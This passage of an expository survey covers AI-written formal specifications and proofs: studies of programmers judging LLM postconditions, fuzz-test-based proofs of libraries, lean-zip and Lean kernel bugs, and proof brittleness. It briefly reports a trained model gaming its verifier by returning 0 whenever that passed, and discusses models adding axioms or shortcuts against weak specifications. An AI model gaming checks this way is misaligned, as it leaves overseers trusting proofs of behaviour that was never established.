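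Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, could tell correct postconditions from incorrect ones. The participants saw short functions with descriptions, each with a postcondition from an earlier experiment by Endres, Lahiri and others. They recognised 73.9% of the correct postconditions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, about the same as random guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, and more experienced programmers did no better.

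The hardest example was a function that returns the sorted elements common to two lists, without repeats. The faulty postcondition required the result to keep repeats from the first list. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the postcondition requires [1, 1]. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the mistake.

In this study, an "incorrect" postcondition is one that rejects some correct output, which makes it too strong, like Gemini's postcondition for the circles. The main result therefore doesn't measure how well people spot specifications that are too weak, which are more dangerous.

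The evidence on weak specifications comes from a second question, which asked how completely the postcondition described the function. For the correct postconditions, Kaufman and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.18 between these ratings and the share of deliberately introduced bugs that each postcondition caught. They take this as evidence that programmers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones. The correlation is statistically significant but far too weak to rely on when approving a specification.

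Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy. Explanations that left out part of the postcondition made participants less accurate than exact explanations did, and more confident than no explanation did. This is a problem for the common plan of having a model explain its specification to a client who can't read it.

In an earlier study, *SpecGen* (2024), 15 PhD students rated specifications of Java programs. They gave the model's specifications an average of 4.54 and the reference ones 4.83. These ratings measure how much the students liked the specifications and don't show whether they would have caught a bad one.

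In a smaller follow-up by Kaufman and colleagues, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. They usually compared the postcondition with the description clause by clause, and tried a failing example mainly when they already suspected a mistake. When they relied partly on intuition, they were wrong in seven cases out of twelve. Showing people concrete outputs that a specification allows might help, since an output such as (3, 6) is easier to judge than a condition about remainders. TiCoder, a tool Lahiri helped develop, takes a related approach by asking programmers about individual tests.

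Experts with enough time can do much better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author with Lean experience reviewed 300 reference problems without help from a model. Each error had to come with a test case that exposed it and a corrected file that passed the tests. The review found errors in 21 problems, and a correctness proof exposed an error in one more. The error rate was highest among the easy problems, at 9.7%, and lowest among the hard ones, at 5.5%, so a reviewer short of time shouldn't skip the easy ones.

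## Case reports from software in use

Software already in use rarely comes with a formal specification, so anyone who wants to verify it must first decide what to prove. Companies and individual engineers have begun to publish accounts of such work. These accounts are good evidence of what can be done and of where any bugs were found, but poor evidence of how often such work succeeds, because people rarely write up projects they abandon and several of the companies sell AI models or verification services.

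### Fuzz tests as specifications

The largest project so far is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a string of bytes to a library, such as an image decoder. A second program, the fuzzer, keeps generating new strings and watches for crashes, so whoever writes the fuzz test doesn't have to supply expected outputs.

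This makes a fuzz test easy to turn into a specification. Call the compiled test P. A fuzzer finds out whether P exits normally on one string at a time, and the specification demands the same of all of them:

for every string b shorter than 64 MB, P exits normally on input b.

*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Claude proved that 239 fuzz tests exit normally, meaning with no crash, no memory-safety error (such as reading past the end of an array) and no failed assertion. Rocq checked the proofs. A fuzzer can try only a negligible share of the strings shorter than 64 MB, because the number of such strings has more than 150 million digits.

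OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the proofs at about 180 million lines of Rocq in total, or about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The proof for a single fuzz test is therefore three times as long as the seL4 proof. This comparison is a poor measure of difficulty, since a proof about machine code has to account for every instruction (here with about 33 lines each). But it does show that the length of a proof matters little when nobody has to read it.

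No valid proof exists for code with a bug, so Claude had to repair the code before it could prove anything. OpenNET reports hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* describes several of them. In one library, a counter could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. An image decoder failed only on an input of about 64 MB, with more than 2 GB of memory in use. Fuzzers would be unlikely to find that bug because they mostly try short inputs, which let them run more tests. Another bug was a vulnerability in libexpat, a widely used XML parser.

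This property is attractive as a completion criterion because other people wrote the fuzz tests earlier and for a different purpose, and every library has to meet the same requirement. The worker therefore has little room to pick an easy statement. OpenNET describes the conversion from fuzz test to specification as automatic, whereas РБК-Украина says Claude did it. A fixed conversion procedure needs one careful review, but if a model converts each test separately, somebody has to check 239 results.

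The guarantee is partial. An image decoder that returned a black picture for every file would never crash, so the absence of crashes would be a very weak specification for a vericoding task. It is much safer here because the libraries already did useful work, and for most of the code Claude supplied only a proof. The patches still need ordinary review and testing, because a patch that made a library refuse every input would also satisfy the property. The proof covers only the patched version, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the old one.

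Some fuzz tests check for more than the absence of crashes. If a test compresses its input, decompresses the result and asserts that the output matches the original, the proof covers that assertion too. But the proof guarantees nothing about code that no fuzz test reaches. One bug that РБК-Украина lists was a logic error that let someone bypass a restriction on loading files, and a program with such an error can exit normally on every input.

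According to РБК-Украина, Anthropic cautions that each guarantee extends only to the properties, inputs and assumptions in the proof, and that the proofs cover single-threaded, statically linked programs for RISC-V processors in a model of Linux. (A statically linked program carries all its library code in one file.) The proofs therefore don't rule out bugs caused by threads interfering with each other. They don't depend on the compiler being correct, because Claude had to verify the machine code, which would contain any mistake the compiler made. But a laptop with an Intel processor runs different machine code compiled from the same source, so its user still has to trust the compiler.

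Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the document that defines the zlib compression format. This is far more informative than a proof that the code does not crash, because a program that does nothing useful would fail to conform. Conformance is also a riskier criterion, because RFC 1950 is in English and somebody had to translate it into formal statements, whereas "does not crash" hardly needs translating. A mistake in the translation could go unnoticed.

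Theorem's earlier *lf-lean* describes a related tool, which takes a Rocq source file and generates a theorem that any valid Lean translation must satisfy. A model then writes the translation and the proof. Theorem argues that this could scale because much of the work on a growing codebase transforms existing features without changing their behaviour, so the old code can serve as the standard for the new. Nobody has to write a specification for each task. As with SpecRL, the weakness is that if the old code is wrong, the specification requires the new code to be wrong in the same way.

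### Longer proofs with a human project manager

Existing tests can't supply a specification for a new cryptographic protocol or a theory of concurrent programs, and people have been more closely involved in these projects. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, reports that the coding agent Claude Code completed many complex proof steps by itself but needed a person to act as project manager. An interactive prover such as Lean can express much richer mathematics than an SMT solver can handle, but it automates less of the reasoning. The prover can reject a bad step, but it doesn't show which lemma to try next or whether the whole approach is worth continuing.

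Galois encourages readers to try this on a problem they know well, and suggests that two hours and a subscription of $20 to $100 a month will produce some surprising successes and interesting failures. Choosing a familiar problem also helps because the person can then tell whether the theorem specifies the right behavior.

Galois has since become more confident. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI can now automate the hardest and slowest parts of verification, and that verification can therefore scale. The supporting examples in that passage come from mathematics, including several Erdős problems and Lean versions of proofs that won Fields Medals. They are strong evidence about proof writing, but they don't address the other half of the work, writing the specification, because an Erdős problem is already clearly stated and the requirements for most software are not.

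Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* illustrates that other half. The company used Claude Opus to verify the mathematics of VEIL, a system it had described in a paper. Verification took one to two times as long as writing the paper and exposed a real bug. Succinct's reviewers never caught Claude adding axioms or taking other shortcuts. A mistake in the definitions that everyone had to trust had made one theorem weaker than the paper's claim, but Claude proved the stronger claim even though the weaker one would have been easier.

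This is rare evidence of a model choosing not to exploit a weak specification. Tan's trained model, by contrast, returned 0 whenever that was enough to pass the verifier. The obvious difference is that Tan's model earned its reward from the verifier alone. Relying on such good behaviour would still be a mistake, because Lean would also have accepted a proof of just the weaker theorem. Succinct found most of its problems only after building a tool that made the statements easier for people to review, and it recommends building one as early as possible.

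AI can save a lot of time and money on verification when the job is well defined. According to Inc. Russia, the researcher Chuyue Sun and colleagues built an AI tool that verified the Signal messaging protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar project had taken three specialists five months. Sun has since joined &Truth, a startup that wants to automate verification for every programming language. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the company Proofcraft, warn that developers who also let AI write the specifications may get a false sense of security.

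### Bugs in verified programs

The best-known test of AI-written verified code concerns lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean. Its central theorem is about a round trip:

decompress(compress(x)) = x for every x.

On its own, this would also hold for two functions that return their input unchanged, so it doesn't show that anything gets smaller. A tester removed the theorems, specifications, documentation and links to the original C library from the code, then let a Claude agent attack the rest over a weekend with a fuzzer and several tools that detect memory errors.

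The post, quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), reports 105 million executions with no memory errors in the application code. The two bugs mentioned earlier were both in code the proofs did not cover. One, in the archive parser, let an attacker stop the program. The other was a buffer overflow in the function that Lean's runtime uses to allocate certain arrays, and it affected every version of Lean up to then.

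The absence of memory errors is weak evidence about the proofs, because Lean is designed to prevent such errors in ordinary code, with or without a theorem. To test the theorem itself, the agent would have had to look for an input that came back changed. The runtime bug is the more useful finding because it put at risk every compiled Lean program that used the function, including programs with excellent specifications.

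Other bugs get through because the proof covers a model of the program instead of the program itself. Category Labs develops software for the blockchain Monad and used Rocq on the parts it considered riskiest. One was "reserve balance", a mechanism that helps the system process transactions in parallel. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* explains that the proof could catch mistakes in the design but could miss differences between the implementation and the model. For a different feature, the company verified the C++ code directly and found undefined behaviour (an operation whose result the C++ language leaves open) that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

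The Ethereum Foundation's verification project narrows this gap by automatically extracting Lean code from production Rust before AI provers start work. People then have to trust the extraction tools, but this is an improvement because a tool can be tested once and reused.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, has a similar gap, which its developers acknowledge. It produces cryptographic evidence that a particular language model wrote a particular reply, and two programs can check that evidence. The developers proved in Lean that the slower program accepts only what their soundness theorem covers. Users are meant to run the faster one, written in C++, which agreed with the slower one on every test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the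 Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to review the Lean statements by hand.

### How the Lean kernel accepted a false proof

Unlike these bugs, the July 2026 fault in Lean's kernel was in a verifier. It let through Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. Rapid7's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-72844*, documents what happened.

A type in Lean can refer to itself inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. To process such a nested definition, the kernel replaces the inner part ("list of trees") with an auxiliary type. It did not check the types of everything it replaced, so a malicious program could hide a badly formed expression there. The hidden expression treated a value of some type W as a structure of an unrelated type C and extracted C's first field from it. The kernel also failed to compare W with C. A value of one type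 could therefore pass for a value of another, which makes it possible to derive `False`.

The resulting proof contains no `sorry` and depends on no axioms, so it would pass both a search for forbidden words and a check against a list of permitted axioms. The attack also used the kernel's normal entry point, with checking at its strictest setting.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out that many proof assistants besides Lean, including Isabelle, have had soundness bugs, and it doesn't rule out that a very serious new one will appear tomorrow.

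Trail of Bits traced September's bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to a different cause, a bug in Lean's low-level function for extracting substrings. The bug was in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The kernel's rules were not at fault. Trail of Bits found the bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

Here is where each of the bugs lay:

| Software | Bug | Location |
|---|---|---|
| lean-zip | An attacker can stop the archive parser | Code with no specification |
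| lean-zip | Buffer overflow when allocating an array | Trusted base (Lean's runtime) |
| Monad client | C++ code diverges from the proved model | Trusted base (the assumption that the two match) |
| VEIL | A faulty definition weakens a theorem | Specification |
| Lean, July 2026 | Unchecked expressions in nested types | Verifier (the kernel) |
| Lean, September 2026 | Faulty string function | Trusted base (outside the kernel) |

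The table can't show which kind is most common, because people looked in different places with different tools. It does suggest fuzzing the runtime and the unverified code at a program's edges after a proof has passed. This found real bugs within days, and rereading the proof would have found none of them.

### The record of human-written proofs

People who wrote their proofs by hand had similar problems. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) examined three such systems and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results. None were in the verified protocols. Most were where verified code meets unverified code, such as the parts that handle the network and the disk, and a few were in the specifications or the verification tools.

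For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Xuejun Yang and colleagues generated random C programs and found that every compiler they tested translated some of them wrongly. In CompCert, the C compiler with a machine-checked proof, the errors came from parts that the proof did not cover. After the developers fixed those errors, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no others. This is better evidence for proofs than the lean-zip result, because the testers were looking for the kind of mistake that the proof excludes, and their method had found it in every other compiler they tested.

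Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, described spending millions of dollars on formal verification, after which the company's own tests found more flaws, Inc. Russia reports. Wilson has a commercial interest here because he sells an alternative to proofs, but his account fits the pattern. If the flaws were in code or behaviour that the specifications left out, the proofs were sound but covered less than one might expect for the money.

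AI-written proofs have not obviously introduced a new kind of failure in finished software, but AI agents have made existing failures much quicker to find.

### Correct code that no longer verifies

All of this concerns whether acceptance was justified at the time. A proof must also keep passing as the code and tools change, so a task that everyone agreed was finished can later become incomplete.

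Quentin Ochem is chief product officer at AdaCore, the company behind SPARK, a language for high-integrity software with its own prover. Seven years ago he proved the correctness of some code that moves data securely between memory buffers. In *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI*, Ochem (2026) reports that the latest version of the prover no longer accepts the code, though it is unchanged and still correct. New versions use different heuristics, which make many proofs easier and some harder, and Ochem's proof relied on several brittle steps.

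Ochem knew how to fix the proof: run the prover, retry the failed checks with a longer time limit, and add assertions to guide the prover where that doesn't help. The work would have taken several days, which was hard to justify for code that everybody knew was correct. So Ochem gave the job to an AI agent, along with the code and the original blog post about the proof. After a few exchanges about strategy, the agent repaired the proof. The agent had unusually good material, since the file recorded why the code was correct as well as what correctness meant. This is a vendor's account of a single case, but the problem is familiar to anybody who has maintained such proofs.

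Solvers are a large part of the reason. Leonardo de Moura created both Z3, the solver behind Dafny, and Lean. A presentation by Lean (2026) reports that Z3 found thousands of defects at Microsoft, but that proofs of whole programs were too brittle because minor code edits disrupted the solver's search. The presentation gives no failure rate and promotes a rival approach, but it is a notable admission about a tool de Moura built. Lean does not fully remove the problem. Its kernel checks finished proofs, but most people store the tactics that generate them, which can also break when a tactic or library is updated.

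One response is to freeze the tools along with the specification. The statement "Version 4.2 accepts this file within the resource limit" remains true for as long as version 4.2 still runs. But old versions keep their bugs. After July 2026, anyone who had frozen Lean's kernel to protect a proof was also keeping the fault that Kumar exploited. Upgrading rightly made the Collatz disproof fail, but Ochem's correct code also failed because of an upgrade. In both cases the user sees that a proof that used to pass now fails, and someone has to find out why.

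The completion criterion could also demand a sturdier proof. It could include Dafny's command for repeating a verification under different random seeds, so that a proof that passes only on a lucky run doesn't count. This makes the work slower, but for the buffer code the added protection would probably have justified the small delay. It still can't guarantee that a proof will survive a redesign of the prover.

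Owners of verified software sometimes limit changes to it. Apple verified a cryptographic library but has to be cautious about updating it because the audits take so long, according to Inc. Russia. Making proofs easier to repair would help a great deal here, and agents are well suited to the task. Repair leaves the specification and the program unchanged, so a simple comparison can detect tampering with either. Unlike someone starting on a new specification, the owner also has good reason to believe that a proof exists, because an earlier version of the prover accepted one.
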